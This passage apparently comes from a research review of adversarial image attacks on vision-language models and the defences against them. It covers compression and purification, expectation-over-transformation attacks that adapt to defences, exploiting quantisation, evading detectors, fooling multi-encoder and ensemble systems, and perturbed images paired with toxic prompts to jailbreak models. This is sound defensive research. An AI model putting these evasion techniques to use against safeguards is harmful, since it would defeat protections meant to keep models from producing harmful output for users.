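Compression does little against recent transfer attacks. Jia and colleagues compressed images for six commercial models, and their IAU-FOA attack still succeeded 80% of the time. DISCO, a learned purifier, reduced IAU-FOA's success rate to 59% and MPCAttack's to 38%. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), M-Attack succeeded on 91%, 34% and 76% of images against three models after compression. Light purification with DiffPure cut these rates to 43%, 10% and 32%, and heavy purification cut them to 5% or less. But heavy purification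 nearly generates a new image, so it can remove details the user needs. Attacks that use more surrogate models can offset some of the protection, as the scaling study found for classifiers defended by DiffPure.

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the objective:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\ \sum_i\ \ell\big(f(D_r(x_i+\delta)),\ t_i\big).$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the attack loss over a defence's random settings, such as the noise it adds. With five images and 20 random versions of each, every step averages 100 terms instead of five, and the perturbation must work across the random settings as well as the images. If the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally and substitute an approximate gradient.

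Reducing an image to 16 brightness levels can erase an attacker's change or enlarge it. The levels are 17 steps apart, so a colour value of 120 rounds to 119. If the attacker adds 6, the result still rounds to 119 and the change disappears. If the attacker adds 8, the result rounds to 136. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can thus turn a change of 8 into one of 17.

The additional conditions need not conflict. M-Attack's random crops and IAU-FOA's simulated lighting already make a perturbation work under many transformations, which may be why compression affects these attacks so little.

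Tests with adaptive attackers give mixed results:

- *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studies attacks that manipulate measures of a model's confidence. Averaging over random noise stopped attacks transferred from another model, but not attacks that used EOT. Strong JPEG compression, tested only without adaptation, left 38% to 76% of the manipulable range and corrupted 3% to 36% of the model's own answers.
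- In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), several purifiers stopped ordinary PGD, yet an attack optimised through one of them transferred to the others. An attacker may therefore not need to know which purifier is in use.
- *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports that its purifier compared well with classical ones even when the attacker knew the defence.

Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the images given to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. The noise moved the embeddings of attacked images back towards those of the clean images, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The researchers acknowledge that the noise doesn't protect against attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

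### Detection

To get past a detector, an image must pass as ordinary as well as deceive the model. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) tested a check on the consistency of visual tokens, along with adversarial fine-tuning, frequency filtering and random transformations. Each defence lowered the success rate of every attack tested on Qwen2-VL. The paper calls these defences adaptive in the sense that the defender adapted to the attack; the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

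Attackers can adapt to detectors too by adding the detector's score to the loss. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) makes evading anomaly detection an explicit goal. Its attack also remained stronger than an older one against purification when both were adapted to that defense, although these tests used a model that produces embeddings rather than text answers.

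Many-to-many perturbations might be relatively easy to detect, because Li and colleagues' perturbed images formed tight groups far from clean ones. A detector could look for such groups, and an attacker who had to avoid them would lose some of the freedom the attack seems to rely on, but this is untested.

### Several encoders in one system

In 2025, Malik and colleagues tested whether using several different encoders forces an attacker to fool all of them. They connected two encoders to LLaVA, each with its own projector. The table gives captioning scores on COCO, a standard set of photographs, under a single-stage white-box attack.

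| Encoders | Clean | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Adding CLIP restored the clean score but removed most of the robustness. The language model receives vectors from both encoders, so corrupting just one set can spoil the answer. Even two robust encoders did barely better than one.

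A system could instead run separate models and act only if their answers agree. The attacker would then have to fool all of them, but ensemble attacks are designed to do this, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that an attacker with full access could jailbreak eight VLMs together about as easily as one. Requiring agreement should help more when the attacker lacks a good surrogate for one of the models, since perturbations transferred poorly between CLIP and AdvXL. That advantage depends on the model staying unfamiliar to the attacker, and none of the tests described here measured how long it would last.

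### Attacks the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects a model against a particular kind of change, usually faint noise up to a fixed limit, but some of the protection extends further. The June 2026 models trained at 4/255 also resisted attacks at 8/255 and attacks that used a different optimisation method, C&W. In the 2025 tests, attacks at 8/255 on 25 images never made LLaVA with AdvXL-G produce any of three chosen sentences, while ordinary LLaVA produced them every time.

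FARE's protection was less consistent. At 8/255, 12% of those attacks succeeded against it. In June 2026, after retraining it at a higher image resolution, Malik and colleagues described it as largely failing at that budget. They also paired images altered to encourage harmful text with about 1,200 toxic prompts. At 16/255, FARE reduced the number of toxic answers from 573 to 274. At 128/255, LLaVA gave 626 toxic answers with FARE and 541 with ordinary CLIP. The most robust version gave 261.

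Ordinary image damage can also lower captioning scores. Between the mildest and thickest simulated fog, scores fell by 14% with CLIP and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. For reduced contrast, the drops were 31% and 95%.

None of these defence tests includes a many-to-many perturbation. *LAMP* comes closest, testing its universal perturbations against PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image to remove a local patch. Masking removes little of the noise when it is spread over the whole image. Training against faint noise doesn't cover the unlimited colour changes in Li and colleagues' border, but cropping the edge of the image would remove the entire perturbation. An attacker who expected the crop would have to move the pattern inwards, over the scene.
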